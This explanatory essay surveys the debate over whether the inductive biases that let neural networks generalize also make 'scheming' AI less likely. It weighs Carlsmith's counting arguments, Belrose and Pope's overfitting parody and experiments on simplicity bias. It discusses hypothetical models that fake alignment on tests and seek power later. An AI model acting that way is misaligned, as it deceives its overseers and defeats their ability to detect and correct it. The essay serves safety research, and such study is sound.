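# Whether inductive biases selected for generalization also govern which goals training instills

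## The argument about overfitting, hidden goals and simplicity bias

In AI safety research, a schemer is a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later for a goal of its own. A non-schemer performs well for any other reason, such as caring about the task. The two can behave alike throughout testing, so researchers have tried to work out from theory how often training would produce each. One argument for expecting schemers is that far more goals would give a model reason to scheme than would lead it to simply do good work. Critics answered that counting goals this way is like an argument that predicts neural networks fail on new data, which they mostly do not. The dispute then moved to why networks succeed on new data and whether the same cause also shapes their goals.

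### Training, inductive bias and overfitting

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large model has billions of them or more. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) sets the parameters. It starts from random values, computes the network's error on a small batch of examples, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats with the next batch. When developers train a model by trial and error instead of from worked examples, a reward score replaces the error, but the process is otherwise much the same.

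A network's input-output function is the full table of what it outputs for every possible input. The training data fix only a few rows of that table, and many functions agree on those rows but can differ on the rest. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning procedure prefer one solution over another that fits the training data equally well. It can come from the network's architecture, its random starting values, SGD itself, or something the developers added on purpose. Simplicity bias, the kind that matters most in this dispute, is a preference for solutions with short descriptions, given a stated measure of description length.

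A model overfits when it fits the training data but fails on new data of the same kind. For example, a polynomial with enough coefficients can pass exactly through ten measurements scattered around a smooth curve but swing wildly between them, so it predicts an eleventh badly. Developers detect overfitting by keeping some examples out of training and testing the finished model on them. A model that does well on these held-out examples is said to generalize.

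### The counting argument, strict and hazy

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asks how likely ordinary training methods are to produce a schemer. Carlsmith assumes that the model pursues goals in a meaningful sense and that it understands that it is in training and how training works. The question is then what goal such a model has, given that it scores well.

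Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins within an episode, roughly the period over which training pressures the model to do well. Several kinds of non-schemer would score highly. One values gold coins in the episode, as intended. Another values something that nearly always accompanied gold coins during training, which is a case of goal misgeneralization, where a model stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than what its trainers intended. A third, a reward-seeker, aims at whatever the grader will score highly, whether or not that involves coins. Each of these models needs a fairly specific goal, whereas a schemer can have any of a wide range of goals. It might want to maximize paperclips, staples or happiness over all of time, and any of these goals would give it reason to collect coins now, provided that doing well in training is a good way to gain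 power later.

From this comes what Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument:

1. Non-schemers that score well need fairly specific goals.
2. Schemers that score well can have almost any goal that reaches beyond the episode.
3. In that sense, more schemers than non-schemers score well.
4. So, other things equal, SGD should be expected to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith does not put much weight on the strict version because of the step from 3 to 4. That step holds if all high-scoring models are about equally likely outcomes, but the kinds of model differ in ways that might well matter to training. He gives the example of a man called Bob who has gone out to eat. The area may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, the ratio is little help in predicting where he went. Similarly, people manage to build cars even though most arrangements of car parts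 are not cars.

Carlsmith also illustrates the worry with made-up numbers, supposing that there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every non-schemer goal. If a single step of gradient descent can halve the set of goals, an advantage for non-schemers equivalent to only about a hundred extra steps of training would cancel the imbalance. His informal understanding is that a very large training run may involve more than a million steps.

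Carlsmith is moved by a looser argument, though he calls it hazy, unprincipled and informal and says he would like a better one. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong further reason to think training won't produce one. The number of goals that can lead to scheming still matters in this version. Carlsmith would not give the same weight to a model that plays along in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, since that is a single odd goal and scheming can follow from a great many. Taking other considerations into account as well, he put the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a model that is somewhat better than human-level, meets his conditions and is trained on long, varied, real-world tasks.

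### The overfitting parody

A few months later, Belrose and Pope (2024) tried to show in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that reasoning of this form proves too much. They applied the form of the strict argument to overfitting. In their version, networks that generalize have to compute fairly specific functions, while networks that overfit can do almost anything on inputs they have not seen. So more networks overfit than generalize, and SGD, other things equal, should end at one that overfits. Belrose and Pope note that people commonly assumed something similar before deep learning, namely that a model with more parameters than data points was doomed to overfit.

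Their worked example is an experiment in which Caballero and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100,000,000 possible pairs of numbers, and the sums run from 0 to 19,998, which makes 19,999 possible answers. An input-output function assigns one answer to every pair, so there are 19,999 raised to the power 100,000,000 such functions, a number about 430 million digits long. Requiring a function to get all 992 training problems right shortens that number by only about 4,267 digits, so the number of functions with a perfect training score is still about 430 million digits long.

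Nearly all the functions that fit the training data are useless at addition. One drawn at random has about a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting any given unseen problem right. Belrose and Pope wanted to know what share gets more than half the unseen problems right, but standard high-precision software rounded it to zero. Calculated using logarithms, the share is roughly one in 10 to the power 185 million. If SGD drew evenly from these functions, nobody would ever see a network learn to add from 992 examples, but the networks did generalize.

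Belrose and Pope argue that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly, so the counting argument cannot be defended by denying this. They cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained classifiers with an added term that rewarded failure on a separate set of examples. These poisoned networks reached almost perfect accuracy on the training data but less than 53 percent on a held-out test where guessing gives 50. Ordinary SGD on the same problem reached 98.5 percent. Many of the bad networks were close to the good one in parameter space, but ordinary training did not find them. Wider networks can express more functions, most of them bad, yet they usually generalize better than narrow ones and never worse, at least when developers scale the starting values and step sizes to suit the width.

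Belrose and Pope then make the same substitution in the hazy argument. There are many ways to overfit and still score well in training, so by this reasoning overfitting should get substantial weight unless there is some further reason to think otherwise. Experience has shown that it should not. They conclude that the main arguments for scheming fail and put the chance of its arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less, about 250 times lower than Carlsmith's figure. The two estimates cover slightly different events, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain it.

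### The researcher-selection reply

Critics of the essay objected particularly to Belrose and Pope's statement that deep learning is strongly biased toward networks that generalize as humans want, since "otherwise, it wouldn't be economically useful." A reader can accept that statement and still ask who created the bias.

In a comment that drew no reply on the LessWrong copy of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one commenter argued that today's networks avoid overfitting because people put a lot of thought into methods that prevent it. Training a network well is hard, and the first attempts presumably failed in various ways, including by overfitting. The success of current methods is therefore no evidence that someone without them should have expected networks not to overfit. The commenter argued that everyone is still at that early stage with scheming, so overfitting,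 which people solved deliberately, is a poor precedent. How much this matters depends on whether developers would get several attempts at preventing scheming, as they did with overfitting, or only one.

Ebenezer Dukakis made a similar point in an October 2024 comment on another copy of Belrose and Pope's essay, after noticing that it shifts from SGD to deep learning as a whole. If ChatGPT generalizes, Dukakis wrote, the likely reason is many years of research into regularization, the techniques that developers add to training to reduce overfitting. The word "regularization" never appears in the essay. Dukakis added that a similar effort might well produce methods for training networks without producing schemers, but that the earliest networks probably overfit by default, and the earliest networks capable of scheming might scheme by default.

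This is the researcher-selection reply: networks avoid overfitting because people searched for methods that avoid it, and no one has yet done a similar search for methods that avoid scheming. The historical claim is a conjecture. The first commenter admits to not knowing the field's past well, and Dukakis makes a similar admission. But the claim has some support from one of the essay's authors, who is on the other side of the argument. Another reader complained that the essay made generalization sound like magic, and the author answered in the LessWrong thread that deep learning generalizes as people want partly "because we designed the architectures to be good". The author gave two further reasons, that human brains work on similar principles and that people and models share a world and see similar data.

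The next reply in that exchange is the sharpest form of the objection. Developers improved the architectures on particular measures, such as error on held-out data and scores on chosen tasks, and a schemer could do well on all of them. The essay's author doubted that, and added that even if a schemer could score well, good scores would not make scheming likely. Another commenter made a comparison with artillery. One could say that the laws of ballistics are strongly biased toward projectiles landing where people want them to, since otherwise nobody would buy cannons. This is true in a way, but the gunners do the aiming, and their record is little evidence of where an unaimed shot would land.

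The two searches also differ in a way that supports the reply. Overfitting is easy to detect, since anyone can test a method on held-out data and drop it if it fails. But a schemer, as Carlsmith stresses, would pretend to be aligned on the tests designed to reveal its motives, so a search for methods that prevent scheming would often lack the signal that guided the search against overfitting.

### The transfer claim

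A critic of the counting argument can accept all of this history and still have an answer. Even if researchers chose today's methods because they pass held-out tests, those methods may have biases that affect more than the features being tested. If the methods favor simple solutions, they do so whenever they are used, including when they shape a model's motives, regardless of why researchers chose them.

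The transfer claim is that the bias which prevents overfitting also shapes a model's goals and makes scheming less likely. Nobody in these exchanges sets it out step by step as an answer to researcher selection, so the version below is a reconstruction from several sources. Belrose and Pope assert that current evidence about inductive biases points against scheming, giving a few brief reasons and promising more. Other critics of the counting argument add that alignment is a question about generalization, since what a model aims at in a new situation depends on how its training carries over. Carlsmith states the inference most clearly, though he does so in order to question it. In his reply to Belrose and Pope's essay, he allows that the absence of overfitting might be positive evidence that SGD's biases also work against schemers. He says such an argument would have to identify a type of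 model that SGD favours, then show that non-schemers are of that type and schemers are not.

Laid out as premises, the claim needs three things:

1. Networks generalize because of a bias built into their architecture and training.
2. That bias also acts on whatever in the model counts as its goals.
3. That bias disfavours schemers.

The first premise doesn't depend on who chose the bias, so the researcher-selection reply doesn't refute it. The premise does require a bias that operates within the training procedure. If developers got generalization mainly by discarding runs that failed a held-out test, that filtering would explain the success, and there would be no training bias to carry over to properties the test doesn't measure. Experiments that measure simplicity bias in networks provide direct evidence on whether training has such a bias.

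The second premise is deliberately loose because people disagree about what a model's goal is. It might be an explicit representation that the rest of the network uses, or only a pattern in the model's behaviour that observers find convenient to describe as wanting something. The bias that prevents overfitting is observed in input-output functions, and its connection to goals differs between the two cases.

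Premises 1 and 2 together support a weak conclusion, that unweighted counts of goals are uninformative. The odds that training yields a schemer equal the ratio of schemer goals to non-schemer goals, multiplied by the ratio of the average chances that training lands on a given goal of each kind. Counting goals gives only the first ratio. In the addition example, the second ratio outweighed odds of 10 to the power 185 million to one, which are far larger than Carlsmith's invented 2^100 (about 10 to the power 30). The example shows that a bias can be strong enough to outweigh a count, but not which goals the bias favors.

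A reviewer of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* made the same point with lottery tickets. You can infer that your ticket will probably lose from the fact that most tickets lose, because every ticket has the same chance. The reviewer asked what counting goals still adds to the argument if some goals are much more probable than others because they are simpler.

One could apply the principle of indifference and treat the possibilities as equally likely when their weights are unknown, but the answer then depends on how one lists the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints uniformly along the circumference,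 1/2 if we choose a point uniformly along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint uniformly over the disk. The problem has no single answer until someone specifies how to choose the chord, and questions about a random goal likewise have no single answer until someone specifies how to choose the goal.

The post's author added an example from biology in a discussion with a reader. Only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA strands that would build a creature at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet selection on Earth readily produced legs. The author still thinks counting arguments deserve some weight as evidence, but less the further they are from how people actually train these systems. This view is milder than the title Belrose and Pope chose.

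The weak conclusion defeats the strict counting argument but leaves the hazy one mostly intact. The hazy argument never assumed equal weights, so answering it requires a reason to think training would avoid schemers. Premises 1 and 2 establish only that some bias affects the model's goals, and that bias might just as well make scheming more likely. Premise 3 supplies the missing reason, which leads to the strong conclusion that scheming is unlikely.

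The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger holds that last view. He agreed in the LessWrong thread that counting input-output functions is a mistake, and said that a sound count has to cover the algorithms or parameter settings that could produce those functions. But he drew the opposite conclusion from the success of deep learning. He called networks' tendency to find simple patterns instead of memorizing "the entire reason why deceptive alignment is likely" (deceptive alignment is another name for scheming), because scheming may be a simple strategy that accounts for a lot of training data. Hubinger accepts something like the first two premises and rejects the third. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Belrose and Pope, took a position in between. He found the strict argument very weak and the hazy one weak, but still thought it was too early for anyone to put the probability of scheming at 0.1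 percent.

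## Why neural networks favour simple functions, and how far researchers chose this

The transfer claim assumes that networks generalize because of a bias built into their architecture and training. Researchers can look for such a bias without training a network, by repeatedly giving it random parameters and checking which function it computes.

### Random parameters and the functions they produce

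In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) did this with a very small network. It takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, passes them through two hidden layers of 40 units and outputs a single 0 or 1. The inputs have 2^7 = 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 bits, one for the output on each combination, describes everything the network does. There are 2^128 such strings, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and the network can produce almost all of them.

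The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's parameters to the input-output function it produces. Many settings produce the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the parameters but not the outputs. To measure how often random parameters produce each function, Valle Pérez and colleagues drew parameters at random, ran the network on all 128 inputs and recorded the outputs as a string, repeating this up to ten billion times. The probability of a function, P(f), is roughly the share of draws that produced it.

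Some functions came up repeatedly in the ten billion draws, which would almost certainly not have happened if all functions were equally likely. The frequencies closely followed a rule that gives the r-th most common function a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one would appear about once in 89 draws. If the rule holds down to the rarest function, the probabilities span some 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can reveal only about ten of these, so the rest is extrapolation.

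The common functions were also simple. The ideal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the string, but no algorithm can compute it in general. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a substitute based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which counts the distinct patterns a compression algorithm stores as it reads the string. A string of zeros scores low, as does 010101..., while a record of coin flips scores high. All the high-probability functions had low scores, and other measures of complexity gave similar results.

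This agrees with a bound that Dingle and colleagues had derived for a broad class of input-output maps:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that random parameters produce the function f, and K(f) is the approximate complexity of f in bits. The constant a sets how fast the upper bound on P(f) falls as complexity rises, and b raises or lowers the whole bound. Both constants depend on the network but not on the function. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the bound.

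The bound presupposes that networks are biased and only gives the direction of the bias, as Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*. They proved that a bias exists for the perceptron, a single-layer network that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. If a perceptron has n binary inputs and its weights are as likely to be negative as positive, the number of input patterns on which it outputs 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2^n − 1. With seven inputs, a random perceptron therefore outputs 0 on every pattern with probability 1/128, whereas a function drawn uniformly from all 2^128 possible functions would do so with probability 1/2^128. Only seven of the functions a perceptron can compute output 1 on exactly one pattern,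 so these have an average probability of 1/896 each. Far more functions output 1 on about half the patterns, and those with the same count share a total probability of 1/128, so each is less likely on average.

The same team proved that the preference for lopsided functions grows with the number of layers of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The proof assumes infinitely wide layers. Lopsidedness is also only one form of simplicity, since the sequence 010101... is very simple but has equal numbers of 0s and 1s. The bias is therefore proven in these cases, but the proof covers only part of what generalization would need.

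### Weakening the bias

Networks might favour simple functions but generalize for some other reason. To test this, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, varied the strength of this preference and measured how well the networks generalized. The choice of starting weights barely changes the preference in networks built from ReLUs, so they used tanh units, which squash their input along an S-shaped curve. In tanh networks, drawing the starting weights from a wider bell curve weakens the preference for simple functions.

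Mingard and colleagues trained networks with seven inputs and ten layers of 40 units on 64 of the 128 input patterns until they made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. They used 1,000 random starts for each target function. About 2 × 10^19 functions agree with any given training set of this size, and a learner that picked evenly among them did no better on the test than coin flipping. On simple targets, networks whose starting weights had a standard deviation of 1 did much better than that, and networks with a standard deviation of 8 did significantly worse than those with a standard deviation of 1. When the target was very complex, all of these learners did poorly on the test. The networks with smaller starting weights also tended to settle on functions simpler than the target, and those with larger starting weights on functions more complex than it.

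In the second group, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. Even this strong bias didn't offset the larger number of complex functions, because the number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. In the first group, the probability of each function shrinks at about the same rate, as 2^−K, so a random network is about equally likely to land at any level of complexity. In the second group, the probabilities shrink more slowly, so a random network is more likely to compute a complex function.

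Wider starting weights also change how SGD behaves, and that alone could harm generalization. Mingard and colleagues partly addressed this confound by predicting how complex the trained networks' functions would be. To do this, they multiplied the probabilities they had measured in untrained networks by how well functions of each complexity fit the data. The predictions captured the main trends for both groups. They also found that wider starting weights led to worse test results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, although those networks were too large for the full calculation.

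### Counting with weights

A small example shows how the number of functions and the bias toward simple ones combine. Suppose a = 1, b = 0, and every function is as probable as the bound allows, so a function of K bits has weight 2^−K. One function generalizes and takes 20 bits to describe. A million others (about 2^20) fit the training data but fail on new data, and each takes 60 bits.

The one good function has weight 2^−20. There are about a million (2^20) bad functions, but each has weight 2^−60, so their total weight is 2^−40, about a millionth of the good function's.

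Now suppose there are 2^40 bad functions, about a trillion. Their total weight is 2^40 × 2^−60 = 2^−20, the same as the good function's. If the slope a is smaller, fewer bad functions are needed for a tie. With a = 1/2, the good function has weight 2^−10 and each bad one has 2^−30, so 2^20 bad functions, about a million, are enough. Something like this happened to the networks with wide starting weights.

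Training data helps by removing bad functions. There are roughly 2^60 functions of 60 bits, and if they behave like coin flips on the training inputs, each yes-or-no example eliminates about half of them. After 20 examples, about 2^40 remain, which again gives a tie. After 30 examples, about 2^30 remain, and the good function is ahead by about a thousand to one.

The overfitting parody fails because it counts functions without weighting them. Claiming that networks always learn simple functions would be the opposite mistake, because it ignores how many complex functions there are. Applying the same arithmetic to goals would require knowing each goal's complexity in bits and how quickly the weight falls as complexity rises, and nobody has measured either.

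Valle Pérez and colleagues used the same idea to derive a limit on error. Let m be the number of training examples, P(U) the probability that random parameters fit all of them, and ε the expected error on new examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

With 1,000 yes-or-no examples and δ = 0.05, a learner with no bias has a P(U) of 2^−1000, and the formula allows an error of up to 51 percent, which is too high to be useful. If the learner's bias suits the data well enough to raise P(U) to 2^−100, the limit drops to just under 8 percent, even though the probability of fitting the data by accident is still tiny.

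### Networks trained to fail

Nobody can list all the functions a large network can represent, but researchers can deliberately train one that generalizes poorly. Huang, Emam and colleagues did this in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019), producing the poisoned classifiers that Belrose and Pope cite. Their method rewards correct answers on the training set and wrong answers outside it. It also worked on photographs of house numbers. An ordinary network and a poisoned one, trained with the same architecture and settings, both reached 100 percent accuracy on the training images. On the held-out test, the ordinary network scored 97.1 percent and the poisoned one 28.2 percent.

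Huang and colleagues then asked why ordinary training never reaches solutions like the second. From each trained network, they moved the parameters in 3,000 random directions and measured how far they could go before the training error passed a cutoff. They used these distances to estimate the volume of each solution's basin, the surrounding region of parameter settings that also fit the training data. The basins around good solutions were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around bad ones.

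That number is less strange than it looks, because volume grows as the radius raised to the power of the number of dimensions. One of the networks in their experiments had 269,722 parameters, so a basin 10 percent wider in every direction would have about 10^11,000 times the volume. Small differences in how well a solution tolerates changes to its parameters are enough to make poisoned solutions almost impossible to find by chance.

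The number of basins matters as well as the volume of each. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, a 2025 paper on how these volumes change with the amount of data, confirms that earlier experiments found much smaller volumes for poisoned solutions. But it also notes that good solutions can each occupy a small volume as long as there are many of them. Their total volume is the number of basins times their size, the same multiplication as in the example with 20 and 60 bits, with basins in place of functions.

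Huang and colleagues also trained a single architecture on CIFAR-10 with 13 methods, two of which used no gradients. The networks from all 13 generalized far better than a linear model with about 300,000 parameters, whose inputs were pixel values and products of pairs of pixels. When trained with SGD, the linear model fitted the training images perfectly but scored only 49 percent on the test, against 92 percent for a neural network of similar size. SGD alone evidently does not prevent overfitting in every model, and much of the difference must come from the form of the network.

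### Random guessing compared with SGD

If volume explains generalization, a network found by drawing random parameters until one fits the training data should generalize about as well as a network trained by SGD. Chiang and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a method they called Guess and Check. They concluded that generalization comes mostly from the architecture and that SGD adds only a secondary effect.

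Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and found that the result depended on the starting weights. They produced 2,000 small image networks that correctly classified 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, test accuracy averaged 82.8 percent for randomly guessed networks and 83.6 percent for networks trained with SGD. But those starting weights were unusually large, which made the outputs so extreme that once a network classified all 16 images correctly, the remaining error was tiny and SGD almost stopped. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 percent, while the randomly guessed networks stayed at about the same accuracy.

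Guessing between two digits is right 50 percent of the time, so random networks that fit only 16 images already had most of the possible improvement over chance, without any training. SGD removed almost four fifths of the remaining errors. The tests had to use very few training examples, because the number of random networks that must be drawn to find one that fits grows exponentially with the number of examples.

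Peleg and Hein found that wider networks generalized better under SGD but not under guessing, which suggests a bias in SGD itself. Deeper networks did worse under both, at least with so few examples. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied the question in a setting simple enough for proofs. The task is to reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements, when every row is a combination of the same few patterns. The "network" is a product of matrices, in some versions with a simple nonlinear function between them.

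For several kinds of unit, including tanh but not ReLU, they proved that Guess and Check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than ignoring the training data. Earlier proofs had shown that gradient descent can generalize well in such settings, so here gradient descent is provably necessary for good generalization. They also proved that for purely linear chains with suitably scaled random weights, Guess and Check improves with depth until it is perfect, the reverse of what Peleg and Hein saw with deeper networks. How much of the bias comes from the architecture and how much from SGD seems to depend on the details of both.

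Mingard and colleagues are more confident that random sampling is a good guide to which functions SGD favours. They cite a 2021 comparison which found that the two favour the same functions "to first order" across many datasets and architectures, and they found the same in their seven-input networks. Peleg and Hein object that the 2021 comparison relied on an approximation for infinitely wide networks. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a difference of a few percentage points in test accuracy is small when explaining why networks generalize at all, but large when predicting which of two good solutions SGD will choose.

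The first premise does not depend on whether the bias comes from the architecture or from SGD, because every training run involves both. The source does matter when using the bound to predict what a real model will learn, because the bound describes only random draws.

Networks trained with SGD also appear to learn simple patterns before complex ones. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) edited images of one class so that their average pixel values, and the correlations between pairs of pixels, matched those of another class. Early in training, image networks classified the edited images as the second class, as though they used only these statistics, but later they stopped doing so. Language models similarly got better at first at predicting artificial text that preserved only the frequencies of single words or word pairs, then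 got worse as they learned more.

### What researchers chose

According to the researcher-selection reply, people developed methods that avoid overfitting, and Dukakis credited regularization in particular. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues had already tested what regularization contributes by switching it off.

Zhang and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gets 10 percent. Inception, a successful image architecture, scored 89.05 percent on the test set with two common regularizers: random cropping of the training images and weight decay, which pulls the parameters toward zero. Without either, it scored 85.75 percent. AlexNet, an older design, fell from 81.22 to 76.07 percent when both were removed. When the training labels were replaced with random ones, Inception still learned all of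 them, and its test score was 9.78 percent. So Inception could memorize the training set, but it still mostly generalized when trained on real labels without regularizers.

This is strong evidence against Dukakis's version of the reply, but it doesn't rule out the more general version, because the same experiments included a plain network with three layers of 512 units. This network had slightly more parameters than Inception and also fitted the training images perfectly, but without regularizers it scored 52.39 percent on the test images. Removing the regularizers lowered Inception's score by about three percentage points, while replacing its architecture lowered it by 33. The plain network scored only slightly higher than the 49 percent that Huang and colleagues got from their linear model, though the two experiments differed in other ways. People designed architectures like Inception for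 images. These architectures apply the same small filters across the whole picture, for example, so the network doesn't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each part of it.

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) looked for the components that produce the simplicity bias. They built many kinds of network, gave them random weights and measured the complexity of the resulting functions in three ways, one of which was how rapidly the output rises and falls as the input changes. ReLU networks almost all computed smooth, simple functions, whatever their depth and however large their weights. Networks with tanh or sine units computed much more complex functions as depth or weights increased. Two other popular components, residual connections (which let a signal skip past a layer) and layer normalization (which rescales the signals inside the network), also biased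 networks toward simpler functions. Multiplying internal signals together, as the attention layers of language models do, biased them toward more complex ones. Network width had no effect on complexity.

To show that networks need not favour simple functions, Teney and colleagues built one with no preference between slow and rapid variation. SGD could train it, but it was practically useless on new data. They also tested an untrained GPT-2, an early language model. The standard version produced fairly repetitive, compressible text, and replacing its units could make the text simpler or more complex, much as in the smaller networks.

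Teney and colleagues side with the selection reply on the history, suggesting that these components probably became popular because researchers, as a community, kept looking for designs that work well on real data. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) later supported this with an automated search in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* They let the shape of a network's units vary freely, trained a network with each shape and adjusted the shape to improve results on held-out data. When they started from ReLUs on image classification, the search gained little accuracy and ended at something very like the GeLU, a smoothed ReLU already in wide use, so researchers had already found a nearly optimal design for these images by trial and error.

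On other tasks the same search found units that were clearly better than ReLUs and made networks less inclined toward simple functions:

- On 16 sets of tabular data, such as records of electricity prices, ordinary ReLU networks generally lost to decision trees. With learned units they caught up.
- On 22 arithmetic and similar tasks, a single learned unit shared by all of them reached an average accuracy of 61.5 percent, against 19.9 percent for ReLUs.
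- When each picture contained both a handwritten digit and a photograph, and either was enough to give the right label, ReLU networks relied on the digit and were at chance when only the photograph was informative. Learned units could shift the reliance toward either one.

These results suggest that nearly every common network design has some strong preference among functions. The perceptron has one, and so did the tanh networks with wide starting weights, which generalized poorly. Researchers' choices determined how strong the preference is and how well it suits the data, and these decide whether a network generalizes. A useful simplicity bias therefore depended on those choices, so the selection reply is largely right on this point.

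Researchers chose ReLUs, residual connections and normalization because networks with them trained more easily and scored better. They were not looking for simplicity, and they discovered the bias towards it afterwards. The usual explanations for why these designs succeed concern the numerical behaviour of training. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) call the bias implicit because nobody explicitly designed the learning algorithms to have it.

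Researchers also selected designs, not individual runs. Mingard and colleagues' networks generalized on simple targets across 1,000 random starts, and Huang and colleagues' architecture did so under all 13 training methods. If generalization came mainly from discarding networks that failed a held-out test, most runs of a good design would fail. Once someone has chosen the design, the bias operates in each run without further checks. The selection reply therefore doesn't refute the first premise, but it does tie the bias to particular designs.

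### Simple in which language?

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that nobody has shown that networks generalize because simpler explanations are more likely to be true. Classical learning theory has theorems about simplicity, but they concern the whole set of functions a method can choose from. If that set is limited enough, good performance on the training data probably carries over to new data. Modern networks can fit random labels, so their set is far too large for these theorems to help. In newer explanations, training picks a simple function from among all those that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that connects the simplicity of a single function to good predictions.

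Valle Pérez and colleagues use an upper limit on error that depends on how probable the data are under the network's bias. Such limits are valid, but they are informative only when the bias suits the data. In the Boolean experiments, the most strongly biased networks failed on complex targets, as this would suggest. Explaining generalization therefore requires a claim about the world, or at least about the data people collect, as well as a claim about networks.

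A further difficulty is that the same function can have a short description in one language and a long one in another, so no function is simple in itself. Kolmogorov complexity has this problem too, since it depends on the choice of programming language, although the choice makes relatively little difference for very complex objects.

In 2024, Teney and colleagues trained networks to add several whole numbers and decide whether the remainder after dividing the total by some number was small, a rule that takes one line to state in ordinary arithmetic. A ReLU network learned the easiest version. On the harder versions, where the answer switches more often as the total rises, it fitted the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other units, including ones based on repeating waves or bell curves, could learn all three versions once their scale was set correctly.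 How easily a network learned the rule therefore depended on the units that researchers had chosen.

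## What the absence of overfitting shows about goals

Researchers kept the network designs that scored well on held-out tests. Under the transfer claim, the success of those designs is evidence about motives. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the designs would have been less likely to succeed if their inductive bias had favoured schemers.

### A test that schemers also pass

A held-out test detects networks that have only memorized their training answers, but it wouldn't detect a schemer, because a schemer would have learned the task and would have the same reason to perform well on held-out examples as on training examples. If a model solved addition problems only so that its developers would deploy it, it would score the same as a model with no further aim.

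Bayes' rule gives the size of the resulting change in belief. Let A be the hypothesis that training's bias works against schemers, and N the hypothesis that it doesn't, either because it favours them or because it is neutral. The observation is that networks trained in this way do not overfit. Then

odds of A to N afterwards = odds beforehand × P(no overfitting | A) / P(no overfitting | N)

If the observation has a probability of 0.95 under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If it has a probability of 0.95 under A and only 0.6 under N, the odds of A rise by a factor of about 1.6, so someone who started at 50 percent for A ends at about 61 percent.

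Even that shift changes the probability of scheming only modestly. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 50 percent chance of being a schemer if N is true and a 0.1 percent chance if A is true. Someone who starts out finding A and N equally likely should then lower the chance of scheming from about 25 percent to about 19 percent. Getting it down to 1 percent would take odds of about 54 to 1 in favour of A. For the absence of overfitting to do that alone, networks would need to have less than a 2 percent chance of generalizing if N is true, and Belrose and Pope do not argue for a figure that low.

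The thousands of networks that have generalized are not independent evidence, because they come from a fairly small family of designs. Once a design has generalized on several tasks, both hypotheses predict that it will probably generalize on the next similar one, so further successes add little. Ten independent observations, each worth a factor of 1.6, would together be worth a factor of about 100, but ten successes by one design on similar tasks are worth much less.

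The researcher-selection reply also matters because selection can hide the observations that would have separated the hypotheses. Suppose a new design has a 50 percent chance of passing a held-out test under A and a 20 percent chance under N. If someone picks one design blindly and it passes, the odds of A over N rise by a factor of 2.5. Now suppose researchers try twenty designs and report only that at least one passed. The probability of that is almost 1 under A and about 0.99 under N, so the report raises the odds by a factor of only about 1.01. A full record of the failures would have been more informative.

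A critic of the counting argument therefore needs a reason to assign the two hypotheses different figures. One possible reason is that schemers score worse. One of the essay's authors doubted that scheming is compatible with good scores, and if that is right, a bias toward schemers would have shown up as disappointing results. But the counting argument is about models that score well, and Carlsmith's schemer understands its training and wants a high score. Any shortfall would have to come from the extra thinking that scheming takes, and nobody in the exchange estimated how large it would be. The other possible reason is that overfitting and scheming have something in common, so that a bias against one is also a bias against the other.

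### Bob's restaurant and Bob's golf

In a reply to Belrose and Pope on 28 February 2024, Carlsmith separated two objections that he found mixed together in the overfitting parody. The first is that reasoning from ignorance gave the wrong answer about overfitting, so people should stop applying it to scheming, even if they still have no idea which goals SGD favours. The second is that the absence of overfitting is itself a clue to which goals SGD favours.

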